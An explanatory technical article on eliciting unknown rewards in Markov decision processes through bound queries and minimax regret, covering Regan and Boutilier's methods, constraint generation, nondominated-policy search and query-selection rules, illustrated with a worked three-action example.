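# Asking users about rewards in Markov decision processes: static and online query strategies for reducing regret

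## The problem: unknown rewards, bound queries and regret

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose results are partly random. At each step, the world is in some state and a decision maker picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the decision maker receives a reward, a number measuring how good that step was. When the probabilities and rewards are known, standard methods can compute the policy (a rule for picking an action in every state) with the highest expected total reward.

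Reward elicitation is used when the rewards in a Markov decision process are unknown. Software asks the user questions, uses the answers to narrow down the possible rewards, and stops once it has a policy that cannot be much worse than the best one. Answering takes time and effort, so a good method needs few questions. Regan and Boutilier, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) set out the basic method. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) compared static and online versions of it on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through everyday tasks.

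### Why the rewards have to come from a person

Transition probabilities describe the environment, and a system can estimate them by calculating the fraction of times that taking action a in state s led to state s′. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) uses this fraction in a procedure that explores and counts transitions before receiving a reward function, so the same data can serve many reward functions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who wants one robot arm to do dozens of jobs, each with its own reward function, without exploring again for each. The elicitation methods here ignore the estimation error that counting leaves and take the transition probabilities as known.

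Rewards cannot be learned by counting observed events. A process's dynamics tend to be the same for every user, but the rewards depend on who the user is and what they want. Regan and Boutilier call the observable reward of reinforcement learning "a convenient fiction", except in a few settings where an instrument can measure success.

An alternative to asking users about rewards is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour. But the same behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions, so observation narrows the set of possible rewards but still leaves many candidates. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point to the reward function that gives the same reward everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so no demonstration can rule it out.

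Regan and Boutilier give three reasons for not asking users to write down the rewards as numbers. People can often tell which of two outcomes they like better, but they find it very hard to say exactly how much better. There may be hundreds of state–action pairs that need rewards. People also confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, so a state with no reward of its own seems good because it leads to a good one.

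*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) notes that even expert practitioners commonly arrive at reward functions by trial and error. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven specialists, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. They tried to match the preferences of an expert whose choices between pairs of video clips they could study. Five of them worked without a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents that learned from the final weights landed on the pad in 20% of trials, with a standard error of 20 points. If that is the spread across the five people, one participant's weights almost certainly worked nearly every time and the other four's nearly never. The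 six who saw a running agreement score reached 63%, after 44 adjustments on average. The groups are tiny, and matching someone else's preferences may be harder than stating one's own, but the participants work with rewards professionally and had only eight numbers to set.

### Policies as visit counts

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, r(s, a) is the reward, and α(s) is the probability of starting in s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γ to the power t, so later rewards count for less. A *reward parameter* is an unknown reward value. It may belong to a single state–action pair or to a feature that many pairs share, as with a fixed penalty for every interruption.

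A small example can carry the definitions. From a start state with reward 0, the decision maker chooses action A, B or C. Each leads with certainty to its own state, which pays its own reward at every step forever. Call these rewards r(A), r(B) and r(C). With γ = 0.9, choosing A is worth

0.9 · r(A) + 0.81 · r(A) + 0.729 · r(A) + … = 9 · r(A),

and likewise for B and C, so each reward counts nine times.

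The nine is an *occupancy frequency*, the discounted expected number of times a policy takes a given action in a given state. Write f(s, a) for it. The policy that picks A has frequency 1 for the choice at the start and 9 in A's state. That makes 10 in all, and the total is always 1/(1 − γ). Not every list of numbers can arise from a policy. The frequencies must be non-negative, and for every state s′ they must satisfy

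Σₐ f(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s, a).

*SPOT* (2025), which studies policies in the form of decision trees, describes the equation as a balance of flows. The left side is the flow out of a state, and the right side is the flow into it, either from the start or from earlier states. Any f that satisfies the equation belongs to a policy. Dividing each f(s, a) by the total for state s recovers that policy, because it gives the probability of choosing a in s. Some writers, including Kim and colleagues, multiply all the frequencies by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1. The constraint printed in the 2009 paper has the discount factor in the wrong place, and summing it over all states gives 1 = 0. This looks like a slip of notation, and the equation above is the standard form.

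The value of a policy is f · r, the sum of each frequency times its reward. The frequencies depend only on the policy and the known transitions, so only r is uncertain. Because the value is linear in r, an interval of possible rewards gives an interval of possible values.

### Regret, max regret and minimax regret

Let R be the *reward set*, all reward functions consistent with the initial bounds and the answers so far. In the example, suppose the system starts with these intervals: r(A) in [0, 8], r(B) in [3, 5] and r(C) in [0, 2]. Let F be the set of all valid frequency lists, one for each policy worth distinguishing. Three quantities build on one another:

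Regret(f, r) = max over g in F of (g · r) − f · r

MR(f, R) = max over r in R of Regret(f, r)

MMR(R) = min over f in F of MR(f, R)

Regret(f, r) is how much less value policy f earns than the best policy when the rewards are r. The *true regret*, which Kim and colleagues call the suboptimality gap, is the regret under the user's actual rewards. Nobody can compute it outside a simulation, because those rewards are not fully known. *Max regret*, MR, is the largest regret f could have for any rewards in the set R. It is computable, and it is at least as large as the true regret as long as the actual rewards lie in R. *Minimax regret*, MMR, is the lowest max regret that any policy achieves. One can picture it as a game in which the planner picks f and an opponent, who has seen f, picks the rewards and the rival policy g that maximize f's loss relative to g.

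In the example, C cannot be the best choice, because its reward is at most 2 and B's is at least 3. Either A or B could be best. If the system picks A outright, the worst case is r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 5, a loss of 9 × 5 = 45. If it picks B outright, the worst case is r(A) = 8 and r(B) = 3, and the loss is again 45.

A policy may also randomise. Suppose it takes A with probability p and B otherwise. Its expected loss can reach 45p when B is the better action and 45(1 − p) when A is. The max regret is the larger of these two values, which is smallest when they are equal, at p = ½. The even mixture therefore has a max regret of 22.5, and no policy has less, because moving probability onto C would only add to the loss.

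| Policy | Worst case for regret | Max regret | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | r(A) = 0, r(B) = 5 | 45 | 0 |
| B | r(A) = 8, r(B) = 3 | 45 | 27 |
| C | r(A) = 8, r(C) = 0 | 72 | 0 |
| A or B, half each | either of the first two | 22.5 | 13.5 |

The 22.5 is an average over the coin toss. Once the coin has landed, the user has either A or B, and the loss can still be 45. The true regret may also be far below the bound. If the actual rewards are 5, 4 and 1, the mixture is worth 40.5 and A is worth 45, so the mixture loses only 4.5. The system must ask questions to close the gap between the regret bound it can prove and the true regret, and many of those questions may only prove that a policy was already good.

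### Why regret and not the worst-case value

The older way to plan for the worst is *maximin*: choose the policy whose lowest possible value is highest,

max over f in F of min over r in R of f · r.

In the example, maximin picks B, which guarantees 27. It would still pick B if r(A) could be as high as 800, even though B's max regret would then be 9 × (800 − 3) = 7,173. With separate intervals, the worst case for every policy is every reward at its lower limit, so the upper limits don't affect maximin's choice. Regan and Boutilier call maximin policies conservative in this sense. Regret compares policies under the same rewards, so a policy has regret under a bad reward function only if another policy would have done better under it.

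An answer that lowers the upper limit on a reward leaves the maximin policy unchanged, however much the answer reveals about which policy is best. A method that plans by maximin and uses the resulting plan to choose its questions therefore fails to use much of the information in the user's answers.

Regan and Boutilier's 2009 experiments support this. They tested both criteria with simulated users and similar rules for picking questions, on a problem of dividing computing resources between two servers with 900 state–action pairs. Under minimax regret, both max regret and true regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only 106.5 different pairs on average, about 12% of the total. Under maximin, the questions covered 68% of the pairs and the policies were worse. On randomly generated MDPs, after the first few questions, the regret-based method achieved better worst-case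 value than the maximin methods, even though maximin is meant to maximise that value. The simulated users answered without error, which makes both methods look better, but there is no obvious reason why it should favour one over the other.

Minimax regret also has drawbacks. It takes much more computation, and it depends on which other actions are available. Adding an action D with a reward somewhere in [0, 7] to the example raises the max regret of the even mixture from 22.5 to 49.5 (the new worst case is r(D) = 7, r(A) = 0, r(B) = 3), even though A and B are unchanged. Regan and Boutilier trace the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. A Bayesian would prefer to put probabilities on the reward functions and maximise the expected value. That is reasonable where good probabilities exist, but it gives up the guarantee that no policy can beat the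 chosen one by more than a stated amount.

The criterion should be chosen before the questions begin. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) develop methods for both criteria and find that the best questions to ask depend on which criterion is used. Minimax regret seems the better fit for a system that has to tell its user how much they might be losing and stop asking when that amount is small.

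### Bound queries and the standard gamble

The simplest useful question is the *bound query*: is r(s, a) at least b? The system picks the pair and the number b, which lies inside the current interval. A yes makes b the new lower limit and a no makes it the new upper limit. In the example, "is r(A) at least 4?" turns [0, 8] into [4, 8] or [0, 4]. Whatever the answers, the reward set keeps its shape, one interval per parameter, and this keeps the computations manageable. (Questions that compare two outcomes cut the set at an angle.)

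Taken literally, a bound query still asks the user to think in reward units, which nobody does. Decision analysts have a way round this, the *standard gamble*: a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery. Take the best and the worst outcomes that could arise and give them fixed rewards, say 10 and 0. These two values only set the scale. Then offer the user a choice between the outcome in question for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The lottery has an expected reward of 10p. With p = 0.4 that is 4, so a user who prefers the sure outcome has in effect answered yes to "is the reward at least 4?" For any two reference rewards the matching probability is

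p = (b − worst) / (best − worst).

Wang and Boutilier used this type of question for one-off decisions in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), before the method was applied to MDPs. In the classical standard gamble, the user must name the exact p at which the two options are equally attractive. In a bound query, p is fixed and the user only answers yes or no. Boutilier notes in *2534 Lecture 3* that bound queries are easier to answer but much less informative, since each answer only narrows an interval.

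Health researchers use standard gambles to measure how patients value different states of health, and their interviews often amount to a series of bound queries. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, the interviewer gave each participant a choice between a guaranteed intermediate result of breast reconstruction and a gamble between their best and worst results. The gamble started with a 100% chance of the best result, and the interviewer lowered the chance step by step until the participant chose the guaranteed result. The interviewer then did the same for the other intermediate results, seven in all.

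Many patients had trouble understanding a postal version of the standard gamble, and researchers judged it unworkable, according to *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*. Reading a choice as a bound on r(s, a) also assumes that people weigh lotteries by their expected utility. Hines and Larson, in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, cite strong psychological evidence that people systematically depart from this assumption. Someone who dislikes risk for its own sake will take the sure thing too often, and the system will record lower bounds that are too high.

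Another possible source of error is anchoring, where an arbitrary number influences a later judgement. Boutilier describes an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and then bid for wine and chocolate. Those with digits above 50 bid 60% to 120% more. Every bound query shows the user a number or a probability, so some anchoring seems likely, though it is unclear how much it would distort a yes-or-no answer. The definitions above, however, treat every answer as true.

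### What "static" and "online" can mean

Both words are common in this literature, and they can describe quite different design choices.

To find the max regret of f, the system must search for the policy g that could beat f by the most. It can limit the search to *nondominated* policies, those that are optimal for at least one reward function in R. In the example, A and B are nondominated and C is not. Realistic problems have far too many nondominated policies to search them all, so the system uses a subset. It can fix that subset before the first question, or revise it between answers by dropping policies that have become dominated and adding others. For instance, a yes to "is r(A) at least 6?" eliminates B, whose reward cannot exceed 5.

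The system can fix the whole list of questions in advance or choose each question based on the answers so far. Vayanos and colleagues call these "offline" and "online" elicitation. They recommend adapting the questions whenever possible, but see a use for a fixed list when no computer is available or when someone wants to compare answers across users. Regan and Boutilier instead use "offline" to mean computing policies before the questions begin.

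A system can ask questions before or during planning. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, by Weng and Zanuttini, puts the questions inside the planning algorithm, which asks a tutor to help compare sequences of rewards as it searches for a policy. Regan and Boutilier's procedure computes a policy in full before each question and again after it.

A system can be static in one of these respects and online in another. In the 2011 experiment, both arms choose questions adaptively, recomputing minimax regret after every answer and using the result to pick the next question. The "static" arm keeps its original subset of policies throughout, while the "online" arm prunes and extends its subset in the ten seconds allowed for each reply. Any gap between the arms therefore measures the benefit of updating the policies, and the experiment doesn't show how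 much adaptive questioning improves on a fixed list.

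## Computing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret

Regan and Boutilier recompute minimax regret after every answer, so the computation has to finish while the user waits for the next question. The example with actions A, B and C needed only a little algebra, but a problem with dozens of states needs an optimisation method.

Minimax regret can be written as one program:

minimise δ over all policies f in F, subject to δ ≥ g · r − f · r for every g in F and every r in R.

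Here δ is a cap on the loss. Each constraint is linear in f and δ, so with few constraints, standard software could solve this quickly as a linear program. But there is one constraint for every combination of a rival policy and a reward function, so there are infinitely many. Most of these constraints are redundant. For a given r, only the best policy under r matters. For a given f, the loss against the best policy is a convex function of r, so it is largest at a corner of the reward set, where every reward is at one end of its interval. Even so, ten states with five actions each have 50 rewards, so the reward set has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

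### Constraint generation

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier got round this with *constraint generation*, which adds constraints only when they turn out to matter. The planner keeps a short list of pairs, each consisting of a reward function and a rival policy, and repeats three steps:

1. A linear program, the *master problem*, finds the policy f with the smallest regret against the pairs on the list.
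2. A *subproblem* takes this f and searches the whole reward set for the reward function and rival policy that cost it the most. The resulting loss is f's max regret.
3. If the two values agree, the planner stops and returns f. Otherwise it adds the new pair to the list and goes back to step 1.

The master value is a lower bound on the minimax regret because the master problem includes only a few of the opponent's options. The max regret of f is an upper bound because f is an actual policy. When the two bounds are equal, no policy has a lower max regret than f.

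In the example, the list starts empty, so the planner can begin with any policy, say A. (Both pairs in the table also set r(C) to 0.)

| Round | Pairs on the list | Policy from the master problem | Master value | Max regret from the subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | 0 | 45 |
| 2 | r(A) = 0, r(B) = 5, rival B | B | 0 | 45 |
| 3 | the same pair, plus r(A) = 8, r(B) = 3, rival A | A or B, half each | 22.5 | 22.5 |

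The loop ends after three rounds, having used two of the reward set's eight corners. If the planner stops it early, it has a policy whose max regret it has already computed, and the gap between the two values limits how much lower any other policy's max regret could be. On 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier found that the gap shrank very quickly in the first rounds.

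### Why the subproblem needs integers

The master problem is nearly an ordinary MDP linear program and can be solved quickly. Almost all the computing time goes into the subproblem, which maximises g · r − f · r. Here f is fixed but g and r are both unknown, so the term g · r makes the subproblem a non-convex quadratic program, and a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

A search for the max regret of f can stop at too low a value if it alternates between finding the best rival for the current rewards and finding the most damaging rewards for that rival. Suppose f picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If the search starts from rewards under which A is best, it stops at rival A with r(A) = 8 and r(B) = 3, a loss of 18, because neither step can increase the loss. The max regret is 27, with rival B, r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 5.

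Dynamic programming, the usual step-by-step method for solving an MDP, doesn't work either. It would let the opponent choose the rewards separately at each step, so the same action in the same state could have a reward of 8 now and 0 later, which the definition of regret doesn't allow.

Regan and Boutilier therefore describe the rival by its values instead of its occupancy frequencies. Let V(s) be the rival's value from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a in s and then continuing as the rival does. A switch I(s, a) is 1 if the rival takes a in s, and 0 otherwise. The subproblem becomes:

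maximise Σₛ α(s) · V(s) − f · r

subject to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(s, a) · (1 − I(s, a))

Σₐ I(s, a) = 1, with each I(s, a) equal to 0 or 1, and r in R.

The program no longer contains products of unknowns. But it maximizes V, so the switches must limit how large V can get. For the action the rival takes, the term with M vanishes and V(s) must equal Q(s, a). For every other action, the constant M(s, a) is large enough that the constraint has no effect. Regan and Boutilier set M(s, a) to the state's highest possible value, with all rewards at their upper limits, minus the action's lowest possible value, with all rewards at their lower limits.

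A *mixed-integer program* is a program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Solvers handle the switches by trying 0 and 1 and ruling out combinations. In bad cases, the time grows exponentially with the number of switches, and there is one for each state–action pair. Regan and Boutilier concluded that the exact method was feasible only for small MDPs.

### What the linear relaxation gives up

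They also tried a *linear relaxation*, which lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the subproblem a linear program, but V may no longer be the value function of any policy. If a state has five actions and each switch is set to one fifth, V(s) can exceed the value of every action by up to four fifths of M.

The resulting reward function is still usable because it lies in R. The planner solves the MDP for those rewards, which gives a valid rival policy and a loss that f could incur. However, a different reward function in R may produce a larger loss. Constraint generation can then stop too soon or fail to converge, and the master problem's value is only a lower bound on minimax regret.

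In tests on random MDPs of different sizes, averaged over 100 runs, the relative error in minimax regret was well under 10% and did not grow with the number of states. That is accurate enough for choosing questions, which was the main purpose. It is less satisfactory as a promise to the user, because the error makes the possible loss look too small. (The relaxed program's own optimum errs in the safe direction, but with fractions of M in it, it may be far too high to be useful.)

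The same caution applies to the two-server experiment, where Regan and Boutilier used the relaxation, which took under three seconds per computation. The max regret they reported there was presumably a slight underestimate. Their figures for true regret are not affected, because measuring true regret doesn't involve the relaxation.

### How hard the problem is in general

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, so a cleverer formulation is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Some favourable cases can be solved efficiently, and Xu and Mannor give algorithms for them.

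Uncertain rewards are still easier to handle than uncertain transition probabilities. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) study regret when the rewards are known and the transitions are not. Just checking that a given policy's max regret stays below a threshold is then coNP-hard (at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution), even if the uncertainty about each state–action pair is independent of the rest. The worst case also need not lie at a corner. In their example with one unknown probability, the largest gap between two policies' values is 7 − 4√3, or about 0.07, at a probability of about 0.54. This happens because one policy can pass through the uncertain transition repeatedly, which makes its value a curved function of the probability. A policy's value is always linear in the rewards, however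 often it collects them.

### Searching only the nondominated policies

A year after their first method, Regan and Boutilier (2010) replaced the mixed-integer program with many small linear programs in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*. They start from the observation that, whatever rewards the opponent picks, the most damaging rival is the policy that earns the most under those rewards, so the rival is always nondominated.

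If the planner already has the set of nondominated policies, written Γ, it can go through them one at a time. For each g in Γ it solves

maximise (g − f) · r over r in R,

and it keeps the g with the largest result. Since g is now fixed, the product of two unknowns has disappeared and the program is linear. When R consists of separate intervals, the planner doesn't even need a solver. The loss is largest when each reward is at its upper limit wherever g visits the pair more often than f does, and at its lower limit wherever g visits it less.

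Regan and Boutilier compared the methods on random MDPs with five actions and three to seven states, 20 of each size. Constraint generation took roughly a tenth as long with the small programs as with the mixed-integer program. They also tested a formulation by Xu and Mannor that puts all the nondominated policies into one large linear program. It took more than 100 seconds once there were over 1,000 such policies.

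The tenfold gain excludes the time needed to find Γ. This is fair if a system computes Γ once, before it interacts with the user, and then computes regret after every answer. But finding Γ can take a very long time.

### The πWitness algorithm

The paper's method for finding Γ is called πWitness. It adapts an algorithm for MDPs in which the decision maker cannot see the state directly. There, the value of a plan is linear in the probabilities of the possible states, just as a policy's value here is linear in the rewards. πWitness works as follows:

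1. Take any reward function in R, solve the MDP for it, and put the optimal policy in the set.
2. Take a policy from the set and change one decision: on starting in state s, take action a, and from then on follow the policy as before.
3. Solve a linear program to look for a reward function in R under which the changed policy beats every policy in the set. Such a reward function is a *witness*.
4. If there is a witness, solve the MDP for it and add the optimal policy to the set. Repeat until no change to any policy in the set has a witness.

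In the example, the algorithm might start from r(A) = 8, r(B) = 3 and r(C) = 0, which gives policy A. Changing the first action to B produces a witness, for instance r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 5, so the algorithm adds B to the set. Changing it to C never produces a witness, because B always has a higher reward than C. The search ends with A and B in the set.

Checking one change at a time is enough to detect that the set is incomplete, even when the missing policy differs in many places from those in the set. Suppose that under some rewards r, a missing policy beats every policy in the set. Then the set's best policy under r is not optimal for r, so by a standard result on policy improvement, some single change raises its value. The changed policy beats the whole set under r, which makes r a witness.

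πWitness runs in time polynomial in the number of states, actions and reward constraints and the size of Γ. Minimax regret is therefore easy to compute for any class of MDPs in which Γ stays small. When Γ is large, πWitness slows down because it has more policies to find and because each linear program contains a constraint for every policy found so far.

### How many nondominated policies there are

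In the worst case, every deterministic policy is nondominated. With five actions and ten states, that is 5¹⁰ policies, or nearly ten million. The number of nondominated policies is usually far smaller when the reward depends on only a few features of the state. Regan and Boutilier tested this on random MDPs whose states consist of yes-or-no attributes. The reward is a sum of contributions from some of these attributes, each with one unknown value for yes and another for no. The table gives their results for 64 states, with 20 MDPs per row.

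| Reward dimensions | Mean number of nondominated policies | Standard deviation | Mean πWitness run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.89 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 10.05 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 707 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 5,514 | 22 hours |

The standard deviations are almost as large as the means in the last three rows, so the means are a poor guide to any single problem.

The number of states matters much less. With two reward attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the mean number of nondominated policies only from 3.5 to 11.3, and the run time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds. Regan and Boutilier call these rewards two-dimensional, but counted as in the table they have four dimensions, and 11.3 is close to the table's 10.2 for four dimensions.

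The table's count also overstates the size of the problems. Every policy's occupancy frequencies have the same total, so adding the same amount to an attribute's yes and no rewards adds the same amount to every policy's value. Only the difference between the two rewards can change which policy is best, so each attribute contributes only one dimension. A system with eight unknown rewards that can vary independently could be much harder than the last row suggests.

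*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) reports larger numbers. Random MDPs with 64 states and five actions had on average 1,252 nondominated policies with three reward dimensions and 10,697 with four. If Oh and Kim count one dimension per attribute, these figures are in the same range as the 760 and 6,116 in the table. The number of states also made some difference in their tests. With three dimensions and 32 states, the average was 716.

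Oh and Kim also found that computing Γ took much longer than computing minimax regret from it, whichever method they used to find Γ, so they set out to speed up that step. Their algorithm divides the reward set into regions, each with one optimal policy. The regions have flat borders, which the algorithm can calculate from the policy and the transition probabilities. In the example, the border between A's region and B's is r(A) = r(B). The algorithm crosses each border, solves the MDP on the other side, and repeats this until it finds no new regions. The work per policy does not depend on how many policies it has already found, so the total time is linear in the size of Γ. On their larger test problems, the algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than πWitness.

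Research on MDPs with several objectives offers a related shortcut. If each objective's rewards are known but the weights between them are not, the policies that are optimal for some positive weights are the corners of the *Pareto front*. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, proved that if the process can start in any state, neighbouring corners differ in the action taken in just one state, except in a negligible set of MDPs. πWitness also makes single changes to find witnesses, but it then solves a whole MDP for each witness, whereas Li and colleagues' algorithm solves one MDP at the start and then moves from corner to corner by changing one action at a time. The algorithm still has to visit every corner, and their tests of the full front used MDPs with only five or eight states.

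A faster search leaves Γ the same size, and the planner must still go through all of it in every round of constraint generation. Interactive systems therefore use only a subset of Γ and accept some error.

### Exact search over a finite list of models

*Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) replaces the continuous reward set with a finite sample of complete MDPs, which may differ in transitions as well as rewards, and minimises the largest regret over the sample. It also uses a mixed-integer program, but the binary variables describe the planner's own policy, whereas in Regan and Boutilier's program they describe the rival's.

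The newest exact method for such lists is KAPS, which Lutz, Vos and colleagues presented in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (August 2026). They designed it for cases where someone must prepare a small number of policies, k, in advance and learns which MDP is real shortly before acting. For instance, a rescue team can train for two plans and pick one after inspecting the site. KAPS divides the candidate MDPs into k groups and looks for the best single policy for each group.

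It does both by *branch and bound*, a search that splits the options into ever smaller sets and discards a set as soon as a bound shows that nothing in it beats the best solution found so far. In the search for a policy, each split either fixes or forbids one action in one state. To get a bound, KAPS solves each MDP in the group separately under those restrictions and calculates how far the result falls short of that MDP's unrestricted optimum. A single policy for the whole group cannot do better on any MDP than a policy optimized for that MDP under the same restrictions, so the largest shortfall is a lower bound on the single policy's max regret.

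With k = 1, Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS with the mixed-integer program of Ahmed and colleagues on 13 problems, with five minutes for each. KAPS proved its policy optimal on nine problems, while the mixed-integer program did so on three, though the policies were often equally good. The maintenance problems are the most relevant to reward elicitation, because only the costs of repairing and replacing a machine vary. There are 18 combinations of these costs. On the version with 501 states, both methods found a policy with a max regret of 59.9, which KAPS proved optimal in nine seconds. After five minutes, the mixed-integer program's lower bound was still almost 98% below that figure.

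These assumptions only partly fit reward elicitation. A finite list can exactly represent a set of reward intervals if it contains every corner, but 12 unknown rewards give 4,096 corners, and the longest list in the tests had 100 MDPs. Learning the real MDP before acting would require learning all the user's rewards, which a short series of questions is meant to avoid. In the example, KAPS with k = 2 would prepare A and B and give a regret of zero, because it assumes that the user's rewards will be known before the choice between them.

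KAPS also considers only deterministic policies. With k = 1 it would return A or B, with a max regret of 45, twice that of the even mixture. If the candidates differ only in their rewards and the policy may randomise, branch and bound is unnecessary, because the master problem with every candidate on its list is a single linear program that gives the exact answer. The NP-hardness proof that Lutz and colleagues give for k = 1 does not contradict this, because it uses MDPs with different transitions. For reward elicitation, KAPS is mainly of interest where a randomised policy is unacceptable, as it might be in a treatment protocol that needs clinical approval.

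## Choosing the next bound query

Once the planner has a policy and its max regret, the system needs to choose a bound query that will reduce that regret. This means choosing a state–action pair and a number b. Regan and Boutilier tested two simple rules in 2009. Both set b to the midpoint of the pair's current interval, so that either answer halves the interval. They differ only in how they choose the pair.

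### The two rules

Write Δ(s, a) for the width of the interval, the highest reward still possible for the pair minus the lowest. The *largest-gap rule* picks the pair with the largest

Δ(s, a).

The *current-solution rule* picks the pair with the largest

max{ f(s, a), g(s, a) } · Δ(s, a),

where f is the policy with the smallest max regret and g is the rival that costs it the most. The regret computation has already produced both policies, so this rule adds almost no work. The product f(s, a) · Δ(s, a) is the amount by which f's value could vary because of that one unknown reward. The system therefore asks about the reward that contributes most to the uncertainty in the value of either policy.

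The largest-gap rule doesn't use the policies, but it comes with a guarantee. If no interval is wider than w, minimax regret is at most w/(1 − γ). The policy that is best when every reward is at its midpoint achieves this bound. No reward is more than w/2 from its midpoint, and two policies' occupancy frequencies differ by at most 2/(1 − γ) in total, so no other policy can beat this one by more than the product of these two limits. With n parameters of equal width, halving the bound takes n questions, so the guarantee is reassuring for 12 parameters but not much help for 900.

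In their 2011 paper, Regan and Boutilier give the current-solution formula with f alone, leaving out the rival, which can affect the choice of query. Suppose action S has a known reward of 9 per step, and actions D and E each have an unknown reward between 0 and 10. With the same nine-fold counting as in the running example, always picking S has a max regret of 9. No mixture does better, because moving probability to D increases the possible loss relative to E, and vice versa. The policy never visits D or E, and the reward for S is already known, so f(s, a) · Δ(s, a) is zero for every state-action pair and the formula gives no basis for choosing a query. Including the rival gives D or E a weight of 90.

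The 2009 formula cannot get stuck this way while minimax regret is above zero. If every pair that f or g visits had a known reward, g would beat f by the same amount under every reward function in the set. The planner could then lower the max regret by shifting f towards g, but f was already chosen to minimize it. The 2011 pseudocode still passes the rival to the step that selects the question, so the shorter formula may just be a simplified description.

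### The running example

At the start, r(A) lies in [0, 8], r(B) in [3, 5] and r(C) in [0, 2]. The planner's policy mixes A and B evenly, so its occupancy frequency f is 4.5 in each of their states and 0 in C's. Multiplied by f, the gaps are 36 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C. Including the rival changes these numbers but not the choice, so the next query is "Is r(A) at least 4?"

If the user answers yes, A's interval becomes [4, 8]. Picking A outright could then lose 9 × (5 − 4) = 9, and picking B could still lose 45. The best mixture takes A with probability 5/6 and has a max regret of 7.5. If the user answers no, the losses are reversed, so the best mixture takes B with probability 5/6 and again has a max regret of 7.5. Either answer cuts minimax regret by two thirds.

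The table follows the rule, with weights from f, for a user whose actual rewards are 5, 4 and 1.

| Answers so far | Interval for r(A) | Probability of A | Minimax regret | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | [0, 8] | 1/2 | 22.5 | is r(A) at least 4? |
| yes | [4, 8] | 5/6 | 7.5 | is r(A) at least 6? |
| yes, no | [4, 6] | 3/4 | 6.75 | is r(A) at least 5? |
| yes, no, yes | [5, 6] | 1 | 0 | none |

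A yes to the second question would have ended the session, because r(B) cannot exceed 5. After the user answers no, a third question is enough to prove that A is optimal. The system never asks about C, and it stops without knowing r(A) or r(B) exactly.

With the rival included, the third question depends on how the solver breaks a tie, because A and B are both worst-case rivals at that point. If the solver returns B, B's weighted gap is 18 and A's is 13.5, so the system asks "is r(B) at least 4?" The answer is yes, regret falls to 6, and proving A optimal takes a fourth question.

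Under the largest-gap rule, the system asks the same first two questions, because A's interval is the widest. Then all three intervals have a width of 2. If the system breaks ties in the worst order, it asks about C, then B, then A, for a total of five questions. If the interval for r(C) had been [−10, 2], the system would have asked about C first, even though C still could not have been the best choice.

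The third question in the table is also the hardest for the user, whose actual reward for A is exactly 5. Repeated halving tends to produce such questions because it moves b closer to the actual reward. In slides for a research proposal, Regan considers allowing the answer "I don't know", which the system would take to mean that the reward is within some distance δ of b. With δ = 0.5, that answer would narrow r(A) to [4.5, 5.5] and reduce the regret from 6.75 to 3.75. The user would not have to guess, though the system would have to choose δ itself.

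### How many questions the rules needed in 2009

Regan and Boutilier compared the rules on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions. Each MDP had 50 unknown rewards, one per state–action pair. Under the current-solution rule, minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The largest-gap rule needed about twice as many questions.

When the current-solution rule had reduced regret to zero, proving the policies optimal, most of the uncertainty about the user's preferences remained, with 67.8% of the total interval length left. The largest-gap rule left 15.6%. Two midpoint questions about every reward would have cut each interval to a quarter of its width, so the current-solution questions must have been mostly about a minority of the rewards.

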